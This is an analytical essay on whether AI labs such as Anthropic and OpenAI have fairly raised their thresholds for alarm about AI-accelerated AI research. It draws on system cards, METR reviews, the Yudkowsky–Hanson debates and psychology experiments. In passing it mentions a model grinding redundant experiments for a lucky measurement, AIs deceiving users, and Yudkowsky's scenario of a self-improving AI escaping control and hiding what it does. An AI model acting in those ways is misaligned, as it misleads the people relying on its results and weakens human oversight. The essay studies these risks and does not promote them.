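The system card gives examples of Mythos Preview's failures. In one, the model wrote a tutorial in which the user found four factual errors, some after asking it to check its facts. In another, it had finished making a program faster but ran about 160 more experiments, most on identical code, hoping for a lucky measurement. In its notes, it called this "pure grind". These are real weaknesses in a researcher, but Anthropic found them by searching reports of problems, so the examples don't show how often such failures happen. An AI might also speed up research enormously while making mistakes that no employee would. Anthropic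 considers this unlikely because so much talent and computing power already goes into improving its models that a narrow skill would have to be extreme to double the pace.

The company also polled 18 employees. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with an earlier model, but it didn't hold those discussions this time. Eighteen people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Still, the poll question was almost the same as the one in the discarded entry-level test, and 17 of the 18 didn't think the model could replace such an employee yet. If Anthropic had kept that test, it would probably still have ruled that Mythos Preview fell short.

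However, the model's abilities had improved faster than the earlier trend, as an outside observer would expect from a feedback loop. Anthropic attributed the extra gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research. More staff, better tools or more computing power can each speed up a company's progress without AI improving itself, so a general speed-up can't meet the threshold on its own. This objection is fair, and the company had written it into the policy before publishing the result.

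The objection was also hard for outsiders to check. Under the policy, it need only be *plausible* that AI caused much of a doubling, so ruling this out takes strong evidence about causes. Anthropic said it was less confident in the conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

Four months later, in its August risk report, Anthropic was still fairly confident that the speed-up during 2025 had come from factors other than AI, but it now considered AI "a key factor" in the faster trends since then (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It concluded that the threshold had not been met because the acceleration was less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

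METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it by then. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra compared METR's published findings with the wording of version 3.4 and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the confidential report.

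Anthropic conceded the point within days, though on different grounds. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks in a prospectus. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that this model didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November it stated that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

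Version 3.4 applies when a company will "observe or expect" a doubling, so a forecast can count. The 2024 threshold already covered an increase that Anthropic had "observed or projected". Counting forecasts is useful because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them. In the same prospectus, Anthropic admitted that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only after it had occurred.

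The November ruling is good evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic would keep raising the bar to avoid meeting it. The company made the test stricter in July and announced four months later that it had met the stricter version. But outsiders can't judge whether the announcement was right, because METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from communicating some material, including forecasts for future models. The prospectus also leaves out which models Anthropic means and how much acceleration it expects from them.

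The immediate consequences seem modest. Anthropic is "evaluating the implications" and has promised further reports. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had already finished one of its plans for this stage, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, on 6 October, almost three months ahead of its target. Its promise to delay development if it is clearly in the lead probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI and Google are close behind. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic also wrote in the 2 November text that it might revise the policy again to ensure that people stay in charge of developing its most advanced models.

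### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical"

OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. Both versions have a "High" and a "Critical" level. The 2023 version covered AI research under autonomy. A model was High if it could carry out new, open-ended machine-learning tasks in a working codebase that would be a significant step towards improving itself. It was Critical if, among other possibilities, it could do AI research entirely by itself, for example by finding and confirming a method that halves the computing power needed. OpenAI promised not to release a model that was still High after it applied safeguards, and not to further develop a model that was still Critical.

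In 2025 OpenAI made self-improvement a category of its own. An AI now reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have helped in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is an agent that is better than human research scientists, or if it makes it possible to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and to keep up that pace for several months. High requires stronger security, and Critical requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has defined adequate safeguards.

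The bar for Critical rose, because several months of fivefold progress is a much larger achievement than finding one method that halves the cost of training. The new bar is also far above Anthropic's doubling. If Kwa's formula held that far, fivefold progress would require an uplift of almost 19. The change to High is harder to classify because the old test measured what a model can do and the new one measures how much difference it makes. AI that writes most of a company's code could well pass the old test but fail the new one.

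OpenAI ruled in February 2026 that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't reached the High threshold for self-improvement. The "research intern" it announced in September doesn't establish whether later systems reach it, since an intern is junior to the mid-career engineer used as the threshold's standard. But if every researcher can run several copies of the intern at once, those copies may help as much as one experienced assistant, and OpenAI's framework gives no method for comparing the two.

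Critics objected in May 2026 that the Critical level triggers too late and that OpenAI certifies its own compliance. The objection about timing is strong for the measure of speed, because a company could be sure the faster pace was lasting only after three months at five times the 2024 pace. By then it would have made as much progress as fifteen months at the 2024 pace would bring. Critical also has an earlier trigger, an agent that outperforms research scientists, but OpenAI decides what counts as outperforming them. One can reply that a duty to halt development should have a high bar and that the High level exists to give an earlier warning, but this depends on OpenAI being willing to declare High when a model reaches that level.

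Self-certification is a problem at both companies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about risk. But Anthropic let METR read the confidential report and publish its disagreement, so the public learned that the August ruling was a close call.

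## Testing the reasons given for a higher bar

People who place the danger at full automation of AI research usually argue mainly that coding is only part of the work. However fast AI makes the coding, the rest of the work limits the overall speedup. Programmers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who made a similar point in 1967 about machines with many processors.

Suppose a project takes ten hours, four of them coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The coding now takes 24 minutes, the other six hours stay as they were, and the project takes 6.4 hours. The researcher works about 1.6 times as fast as before. In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, then

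speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here 1 − *p* is the work that AI doesn't touch, and *p*/*s* is the time that the faster work still takes.

| Share of work sped up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

The column for AI that works a hundred times faster supports setting the bar near full automation. The overall speedup is only about 9 times while people still do a tenth of the work, but it jumps to 100 times when AI takes over that tenth as well. If coding were 40% of the work, even instant coding would speed up the whole only 1.7 times.

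The table also shows why partial automation matters. At a speedup of 5.3, a company would do five years of research in under a year, with people still doing a tenth of the work. If AI is only ten times faster than people, automating that last tenth would less than double the speed. The size of this final gain depends on *s*, which people who use this argument rarely state.

It is easy to get *p* wrong because it is the share of working time that a task took before AI, which can be much smaller than the share of the output that AI now produces. AI writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, but if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, *p* is at most 0.5 until AI speeds up something else, and the overall speedup can't exceed 2.

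Thomas Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding tools was 2.5, which is above that limit because Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job, with the same amount of code and other work. Kwa's general formula reduces to Amdahl's law in the extreme case where research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, but he rejects that case. His standard formula assumes that researchers can partly replace other work with code that is now faster to write. Under that assumption, making 40% of the work ten times faster gives a speedup of 2.5 instead of the 1.6 given by Amdahl's law, and making 90% of it ten times faster gives 7.9 instead of 5.3. Someone who uses Amdahl's law to justify waiting is therefore using a formula that gives low estimates of the speedup from partial automation.

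But the law can also overestimate the speedup, because it assumes that the remaining human work doesn't grow. Anthropic found that as AI produced more code, human code review became a bottleneck. Employees also came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. Claude now relieves some of the review bottleneck by checking proposed changes before they go in. A test on old code suggested that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website for Claude.

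### Computing power

AI research also needs computers for experiments, and faster staff don't make the computers any faster. Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate the effect of this limit in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Anthropic's staff had estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Greenblatt asked how much faster everyone at the company would have to work without AI for the company to be as well off as it is with AI. His guess was about 1.55 times as fast, though he had little confidence in it.

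He calculates that with the same computers, a true fourfold uplift would make research on better methods go 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. He thinks better methods account for about two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. Faster staff don't speed up the growth in training runs, so overall progress would be ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75, times as fast. Doubling the overall rate would take an uplift of about 5.3 times.

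Kwa needed an uplift of only 3.5 to double the rate of progress because he left out the step about training runs. With that step, his uplift of 2.83 multiplies the rate of progress by about 1.5 instead of 1.77. The exponent is also uncertain. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and across that range a fourfold uplift would multiply the rate of progress by 1.3 to 2.1.

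This is a good reason to expect less from AI-assisted coding, but it doesn't support setting the bar at full automation. Computing power will be just as scarce when AI takes over the last human task. By Greenblatt's formula, even an uplift of 25 would make progress only a little over four times as fast. Anyone who thinks computing power is the main limit should expect full automation to speed up progress less too, and so has less reason to set the bar there.

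### Research judgement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, doubts that even very capable AI will set off a runaway process. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects, he argues that AI is improving AI, but that the process loses too much along the way. A runaway process would require AI to keep building better AI, each generation to bring bigger improvements than the last, and friction to stay low. Lambert expects that, in hindsight, progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

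One of Lambert's reasons is that AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set. A model with a better score isn't always more useful, and the best researchers have to get many ideas to work together. He thinks more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially in getting it without making the model worse at something else. During his PhD, from 2017 to 2022, he also saw great excitement about a similar promise, software that would design AI models automatically, but it never changed his job.

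Lambert's other main reason is that each extra agent adds less. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, and a few people can make good use of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. He thinks AI managers would soon have the same problem, because similar models tend to produce similar ideas. He also makes the smaller point that company leaders will keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

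Lambert's argument gives little support to people who put the danger at full automation. Most of the friction he describes would remain even with no people on the project, since AI managers would also run out of good tasks and test scores would still be a poor guide to a model's usefulness. If he is right, full automation wouldn't produce runaway improvement either. Anyone who uses his argument to defend that bar has to explain why full automation would remove the friction.

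Lambert's view is also hard to test, because he gives no rate of progress that would change his mind. He remarks that the bottom of every S-curve feels like an exponential, which is true, but it lets him explain away almost any burst of speed. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025, which doesn't look much like a straight line but doesn't look like runaway progress either.

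Anthropic takes up the related objection that choosing what to work on matters most in research, and that people still do it. It first answers that brilliant new ideas are rare. Inventions like the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and most progress between them comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is getting good at that kind of work. By Anthropic's count, its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although Claude judged the successes.

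Anthropic also argues that progress would speed up even if Claude never developed good judgement. It estimates that setting directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If that means 5% of researchers' time, Amdahl's law caps the speedup at 20 times, which is still large enough to be concerning.

Its most ambitious answer is that judgement may be another skill that AI lacks at first and later acquires. AI once couldn't explain why a joke is funny, work out what other people are thinking or solve riddles about language, and now it can. How convincing this argument is depends on how one interprets those successes. For example, a sceptic who thinks that models used word association to solve the Winograd schemas, a set of riddles about language, will not expect real judgement to come next.

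A better objection, which doesn't depend on the AI effect, is that research judgement is harder to train than riddle-solving. Riddles have known answers, so a developer can train a model on thousands of them and check every answer. But it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was good, and even then nobody knows how the alternatives would have turned out. Lambert points out that AI's writing has mostly stopped improving because readers want different things. He expects AI's research ability to level off too, though at a much higher level, because there are too many things to try and the goal is too broad. Anthropic accepts that more data and computing power might be unable to provide judgement, but thinks this unlikely because none of the abilities it can measure has stopped improving yet.

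Neither side's evidence settles whether AI will acquire research judgement. Preparing for full automation would waste some effort if it never does. But if AI acquires judgement the way it acquired the other skills, the last bottleneck could disappear within a few generations of models, and a bar for alarm set at full automation would give very little notice.

### Whether the reason is older than AI coding

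Robin Hanson made the bottleneck argument long before AI could write useful code. In 2008, while debating Eliezer Yudkowsky, he raised the case of Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team introduced the mouse in 1968. Engelbart wanted to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In *Friendly Teams*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that the team never got far ahead of everyone else. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

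Fourteen years before ChatGPT came out, Yudkowsky gave a different explanation, which is almost exactly today's argument about coding. A computer makes it easier to cut and paste, but most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort went into struggling with the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20% would be only 2%. An improvement that small does little to help people invent the next tool, so the chain reaction dies out. Yudkowsky concluded that a sudden takeoff has to include as much as possible of the work that drives it.

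A reader at Overcoming Bias stated the bar in a comment on Yudkowsky's December 2008 post about self-improvement. The reader argued that computers had been helping to design better computers for decades, and thought one of the few dramatic steps left would come when "humans drop out of the loop".

The debate also offers a reason to treat full automation as a matter of degree. Yudkowsky noted that a machine might be able to make 25%, 50%, 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need an expensive chip from outside. If several countries were developing such machines, he thought, there might be no single day when one of them suddenly achieved true self-replication. AI research could be automated in similar stages, though Yudkowsky expected AI to advance in sharper jumps.

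His 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, is less useful as a precedent. When Yudkowsky announced it in *New report*, he highlighted a new idea that the growth of our ancestors' brains suggests extra brain size became more and more worthwhile, presumably because the brain's wiring had improved. That argument concerns how much a smarter mind gains from further improvements and has little bearing on the tasks AI can't yet do. It is relevant to Lambert's essay, which cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's claim that intelligence gets harder to understand the more we learn about it. Evolution doesn't seem to have met a similar obstacle on the way to human brains, but it works differently from a research team.

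The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. On that view, an AI slightly worse than one that can do everything should already have large effects, which makes partial automation important. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that having 95% of the technology needn't produce even 10% of the effect. He gave the example of chimpanzees, which have most of the brain machinery that humans have but haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

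Yudkowsky illustrated this with an AI at DeepMind that helps with experiments and tentatively helps to build smaller AIs. The company then has the next generation work on itself, and that generation gets out of control. He presented this as one of many possible paths, but it shows that by 2021 he already thought that AI-assisted research might precede the disaster without seeming disastrous itself.

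If Yudkowsky is right about the last 5%, it is reasonable to expect an explosion at full automation, so an alarm that waits for full automation would come far too late. In another of his examples, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing might appear only two hours before one that can hide everything.

So nobody invented the bottleneck argument to explain away coding agents, but that doesn't excuse everyone who uses it. A writer who named AI coding as the danger sign in 2022, and adopted the bottleneck argument only once AI was doing the coding, would have a good reason for the new bar but should still admit to readers that the old one was a mistake.

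### What a fair revision looks like

Suppose a writer thinks there is a 10% chance that dangerous self-improvement is near. Her milestone is AI coding, which she thinks is 90% likely to have happened if the danger is near and 30% likely if it isn't.

In 1,000 situations like hers, the danger would be near in 100, and 90 of those would include the milestone. The danger wouldn't be near in the other 900, but 270 of those would include the milestone too. If she sees the milestone, she is in one of 360 situations, and the danger is near in 90 of them, so her estimate should rise from 10% to 25%. If she looks and the milestone hasn't happened, she is in one of the other 640 situations, and the danger is near in only 10 of them, so her estimate should fall to about 1.6%.

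She has a 36% chance of ending up at 25% and a 64% chance of ending up at 1.6%, and these have to average out to the 10% she started with. So she can't be reassured by the milestone's absence unless she would be more worried if she saw it.

Once AI is writing code, she may decide that the milestone was a poor sign of danger, perhaps because she now thinks it was 90% likely whether or not the danger was near. In that case, neither its arrival nor its earlier absence is evidence about the danger. If she had lowered her estimate from 10% to 1.6% because AI couldn't code, she has to go back to 10%, which is about six times as high.

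The two changes don't have to be the same size. Suppose the milestone is 99% likely if the danger is near and 80% likely if it isn't. Seeing the milestone raises her estimate only from 10% to 12%, while not seeing it would have lowered her estimate to about 0.6%. AI coding may well be this kind of milestone, since it is hard to imagine AI automating all of AI research without being able to code, but easy to imagine AI that codes well and does little else. A worried writer can therefore reasonably say that AI coding changed her estimate only slightly.

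In real disputes nobody knows these percentages, and a writer who picks them after seeing the result can justify almost any reaction. It helps to say beforehand how much a result would matter. Greenblatt did this with Anthropic's survey. He wrote that if he came to believe the uplift was fourfold, his median estimate of the time until AI could take over coding would fall from four years to about 1.3, and his estimate for parity between AI and people in AI research from five years to about 2.5. He also guessed that some people at Anthropic would lengthen their forecasts if they learned the uplift was lower than they thought.

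Greenblatt noticed an example of the opposite in the system card for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had argued that even if AI was behind the recent jump in progress, earlier models must have caused it, so the jump was not evidence against the new one. He thought this was backwards, though not a major problem. If weaker models speed up research a lot, a stronger one will probably speed it up more.

### Four checks

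Anyone who raises a bar should be able to answer four questions:

1. Was the reason on record before AI met the old bar?
2. Does the person concede that meeting the old bar changed their estimate, at least a little?
3. Can other people tell whether AI has met the new bar?
4. Will there still be time to act once it has?

Someone who has good answers to the questions about the reason and the estimate is probably revising the bar honestly. The new bar could still be useless if nobody can tell when AI meets it, or if it is too late to act by then.

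The Winograd schemas are a good AI-effect case to test this on, because the people involved wrote down their standards. Hector Levesque ruled out word association from the start, so this reason for discounting a high score came before machines achieved one. Ernest Davis, Leora Morgenstern and their colleagues conceded that machines had defeated the challenge, but they should also concede that the high scores are evidence of common sense. If the best machine's score of 58% in 2016 was evidence that machines lacked common sense, then scores above 90% must be at least slight evidence that they have some. The evidence may be only slight, because a machine that relies on word associations might pass nearly as often as a person with common sense.

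It was easy to check whether a machine met the new bar, because Keisuke Sakaguchi's team published its filtered problems along with scores for people and machines. The question about time hardly matters here, because nobody needs to prepare for machines that understand pronouns, and a sceptic who admits five years late that they can do so has done little harm.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the best-documented case of a raised bar for alarm. The company gave its reason for caring about the overall pace of progress in 2024, but the case for dropping the entry-level test is weaker. Lambert's point about extra agents might justify it, since a thousand junior researchers without direction may not achieve much. But Anthropic dropped the test two weeks after admitting it was getting harder to show that its models fell short.

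The company did concede an update, most clearly when it announced in November that it had met the threshold.

Anthropic's new bar is much harder to observe than the Winograd researchers' was. In April, the company estimated that doubling its progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, or about 40. Greenblatt's figure is 5.3, and he reports that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8. Kwa's figure is 3.5. Greenblatt allows that Anthropic may only have meant that its staff would by then give answers like 40 in a survey. Even so, outsiders can't tell how close a company is to a threshold when estimates of the uplift needed to reach it differ by a factor of ten. METR avoided this problem by measuring the pace of progress directly, but its estimates also had a wide margin of error.

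The threshold does worst on the question about time. It counts only the acceleration from AI, but computing power is also growing, roughly tripling each year. Kwa imagines a company whose computing power grows eightfold in two years while its uplift rises to about 3.5. By his formula, its research would be going 5.1 times as fast before it reached the threshold, and AI would be doing more than 90% of the coding. Anthropic can act earlier by counting a doubling it expects, but that helps only if its forecasts are good.

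Setting the bar at full automation would leave even less time. The work people still do limits the speed of research, so an alarm that sounds only when none of that work is left will sound when research is already moving at its fastest. If AI works a hundred times faster than people, research will pass a 9-fold speedup and then a 50-fold speedup before the alarm sounds.

Someone who accepts the bottleneck argument can expect the explosion to come at full automation and still set the alarm well before then. The alarm could be based on the share of research that AI leads, which Anthropic already estimates. That share had reached about a quarter by August, and a company could commit now to treating 50% as a reason for alarm.

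## Looking for a shared cause and for motive

The four checks can show whether someone revised a bar fairly, but not why they revised it. The reason affects how much suspicion of one revision should extend to the other. If wounded pride explains both the AI effect and the rising bar for alarm, anyone who distrusts the first should also distrust the second. If people revised both bars because they learned that an early test was bad, both revisions may be right.

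Six causes seem plausible, and they lead to different predictions.

| Candidate cause | Sceptics about machine intelligence should | Worried writers should |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to human uniqueness | Discount the abilities they prize in people | Have little reason to raise the bar, since they already expect machines to surpass people |
| Loss of mystery | Discount an ability once they can explain how the machine does it | Stop fearing what they can explain and go on fearing what they can't |
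| Habituation | Count fewer things as intelligent as clever machines become common | Count fewer things as alarming as warning signs become common |
| Discovery that a proxy was poor | Drop particular tests and say what was wrong with them | Move the bar up or down, depending on what they learned |
| Fear of looking foolish | Dismiss machines for as long as their colleagues do | Keep the bar high while worry is unpopular, and lower it as worry becomes respectable |
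| Commercial interest | Show no common pattern, since most have nothing to sell | Advertise abilities, if they work for an AI company, but deny reaching thresholds that cost it money |

### Pride and mystery

Pride is a much more plausible motive for the sceptics than for the worried writers. Santoro and Monin found that people who had just read about AI gave more weight to traits such as love and humour, which machines seem to lack. Most worried writers already expect machines to surpass people at nearly everything, so a machine that codes better than they do is no new threat to their pride.

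AI researchers may be an exception, because their own craft is now at stake. Anthropic quotes an employee who feels on good days that "everything is automated and better and faster than I ever will be". Another thinks people's remaining advantage is seeing the bigger picture. A researcher who says AI won't be dangerous until it has good research judgement is setting the bar at the skill she is probably proudest of. Still, Anthropic suggests in the same post that judgement may be another skill that AI will acquire, which a researcher protecting her pride would be unlikely to publish.

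Loss of mystery fits the case of Deep Blue. Anyone could understand that it won by searching very fast, and after that its chess looked less like thought. But nobody can explain in similar detail how a language model writes a program. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed". He compares studying it to neuroscience, in which researchers find many small mechanisms but can't fully describe what the whole system does. If understanding removed the fear, people should be more afraid of today's AI than they were of Deep Blue. A sceptic can still call today's AI "just statistics", but that description is too general to explain any particular ability.

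### Why early milestones mislead

In a 2017 essay about why AI has no fire alarm, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect early tests to fail even if everyone is honest. People are unsure how much intelligence each task requires, so the tasks that machines master first will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people overestimated most.

Suppose experts rate ten tasks at difficulty 11 on some scale, but the true difficulties are 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20. As machines improve, they first master the task at 2. The experts would then be right to conclude that the task was easier than it looked, not that a machine had reached level 11. But a machine that has mastered eight of the ten must be at level 16 or above, so the experts can no longer explain all its successes by saying that the tasks were easier than they looked.

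This applies to bars for alarm as much as to tests of intelligence, so it is a good candidate for a shared cause. It is also compatible with bars being lowered. Soares and Bensinger describe how their institute came to think that AI could kill everyone without first redesigning itself, and several of Anthropic's past models would meet its new threshold for sabotage. People who only wanted to postpone the alarm would have had little reason to make either change.

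Anyone can call a task easy after a machine has done it. Yudkowsky guarded against this by looking at the machine's method. Deep Blue's techniques hardly generalised, so he thought we mostly learned about chess from its victory. AlphaGo seemed to him to apply fairly general techniques to one game, and he took its victory as a sign that existing methods would go further than he had expected.

By that standard, AI coding should count for more than either game. The language models that write code also hold conversations, prove theorems and run experiments, so nobody can plausibly dismiss their coding as a trick that works only for code. A worried writer who wants to discount AI coding needs another argument, such as the one about bottlenecks.

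### Unwelcome results

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published experiments on how people treat evidence they don't like. In one, they said they were testing people for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, so everyone saw the same thing.

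Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* reprints a description by another psychologist, Dan Gilbert, in which people hoping for green stared at the strip much longer before accepting the result. Ditto and Lopez also found that people with the bad result were more likely to repeat the test and could think of more things that might have made it inaccurate.

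In another experiment, people judged a student's intelligence from damning information on a set of cards. They turned the cards over one at a time and could stop once they had reached a firm conclusion. People who liked the student kept turning over cards, apparently looking for something favorable, while people who disliked the student stopped after a few.

A sceptic doesn't want the machine to have passed. A worried writer is more like the people with the saliva strip. Someone who thinks self-improving AI may kill everyone has good reason to hope that it hasn't started, and may keep looking for reasons why AI writing 80% of a company's code doesn't mean what it seems to mean. The experiment with the cards suggests that a writer with friends at an AI company may also want a little more evidence before deciding that the company has become dangerous.

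However, extra scrutiny isn't always bias. Most people who take a medical test have good reason to think they are healthy, so the bad result was surprising as well as unwelcome, and surprising results are worth checking. Ditto and Lopez's participants also decided privately, within minutes, about an enzyme they knew nothing about, whereas AI experts have months to think and critics who remember what they said before.

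Expertise may not help much, though. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge write that scientists more or less accept findings that confirm a hypothesis but hunt for flaws in a study that contradicts it. They leave open whether this is irrational, but they think it helps bad theories survive longer than they should. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990) that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. An expert can do this more easily than most people. So even if the bottleneck argument is sound, it could be the justification that allowed a motivated writer to raise the bar.

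Comparing how one person treats evidence for and against alarm can reveal this kind of bias. Ryan Greenblatt does well on that comparison. He works on AI safety, yet he rejected both Dario Amodei's 90% claim, which would have made the situation look more alarming, and Anthropic's argument about its jump in progress, which made it look less alarming.

### Getting used to warning signs

Habituation has some of the clearest experimental support. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. At first, about half were blue. For some participants the share then fell gradually to around one in twenty, and they began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the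 effect and paid them to resist it. When blue dots became more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed. Similarly, when threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they began to see innocuous ones as unethical.

That last result is the one relevant to AI, because both clever machines and warning signs have become more common. It suggests that people who hear every week about an AI deceiving its users will stop counting the borderline cases, much as Scott Alexander described, and that people who use capable machines all day will call fewer of them intelligent. So habituation could be a shared cause, and it requires no bad motive, since nobody in the experiment cared whether a dot was blue. Levari and colleagues also observed individual people changing their standards, which Santoro and Monin's design couldn't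 reveal.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. People who search images for a rare target usually become less willing to say that they have found one, so they miss more of them (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021). *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people who look for cancerous blood cells, found that feedback determines which effect appears. People who are told after every judgement whether they were right become more cautious about reporting a rare target, while people who are never told start to count more things as the target.

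AI experts get almost no feedback on their judgements about dangerous AI. They don't learn the next morning whether Claude's latest coding work brought a loss of control closer, so they are more like the people whose idea of blue drifted. An uneventful year may feel like feedback, but it shows only that the danger hasn't arrived yet.

Habituation is a good explanation of why people shrug off small incidents but a poor one of why a company deliberately rewrites a definition. The dots differed only in shade, and there was no written definition of blue. A safety policy that specifies two years of progress in one year leaves less room for its meaning to drift, and when Anthropic changed that condition, it published a list of the changes.

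### Smoke under the door

In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded to the smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody responded, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. If each student in a group had been as likely to respond as a student alone, someone would have responded in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). When the other two people in the room were actors pretending not to care, only 10% of students responded.

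The usual explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky. Each student tries to appear calm while checking whether the others are worried, and sees only calm faces.

Yudkowsky built his 2017 essay around this experiment. He pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, since most alarms are false. People leave the building because they know everyone else has heard the alarm too, so nobody will laugh at them for leaving. He predicted that there would be no such alarm for artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities). He argued that any sign before its arrival would be open to dispute, and that people who waited for agreement would wait until it was too late.

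Some of Yudkowsky's evidence came from a conference panel where well-known AI researchers had agreed that such AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them suggested a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and a score of 80% or 90% on the Winograd schemas, where machines were then getting 50–60%. A system reached about 70% within months, and language models had passed 90% by 2019, so the Winograd forecast held narrowly, if at all. Yudkowsky concluded that most of the panel's confidence had come from a wish to sound sober rather than from any model of what AI would be able to do.

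Yudkowsky interpreted a survey of 352 AI researchers in a similar way. One group collectively gave even odds that within 44 years machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. The other group, asked the almost identical question of when machines could take over every *occupation*, gave 121 years. Yudkowsky attributed the gap to a social sense of which answer is desirable. Readers of the essay suggested instead that the second group may have chosen a later date to stay consistent with the dates it had already given for several particular occupations.

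Fear of looking foolish could hold back both a sceptic who is privately impressed and a worried writer who privately thinks the danger has arrived. In both cases, the fear should weaken as worrying about AI becomes respectable. By 2026 such worry was far more respectable than in 2017, and Anthropic had built much of its reputation on it, yet the company raised its threshold for AI research that February and again in July.

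The experiment also differs from the debate about AI because the students kept quiet, so each could mistake the others' silence for calm. AI experts have been arguing in public for years, and everyone knows that some of them are very worried. But Yudkowsky's narrower point, that a disputable sign doesn't produce agreement, still holds. He imagined that shortly before the end, people would still be pointing out that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation. AI does both today, and people now point to other things it can't do.

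One reader of the essay noted that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drilled them as children. A written threshold with agreed consequences could serve as a similar drill, but it would work less well if the company kept changing the threshold.

### What people stand to gain

Writers who have warned about self-improving AI for years might want vindication, and could have announced that the danger had arrived when AI began to write most of the code. But they might also have motives for raising the bar. They might want to stay credible, since a false alarm makes the next one harder to believe. They might want to believe that there is still time, or to keep good relations with AI companies that offer data, access and jobs.

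A critic can find a motive whether a writer raises the alarm early or late. If the critic would have blamed vanity for an early alarm and timidity for a late one, a late alarm is no evidence of timidity. The accusation is testable only if the critic says beforehand which motive is stronger in a particular person.

An AI company gains when customers and investors think its models are powerful, and loses when a safety threshold forces it to spend money or slow down. If commercial interest influences what its staff say, they should be quick to announce abilities and slow to concede that a model has reached a threshold.

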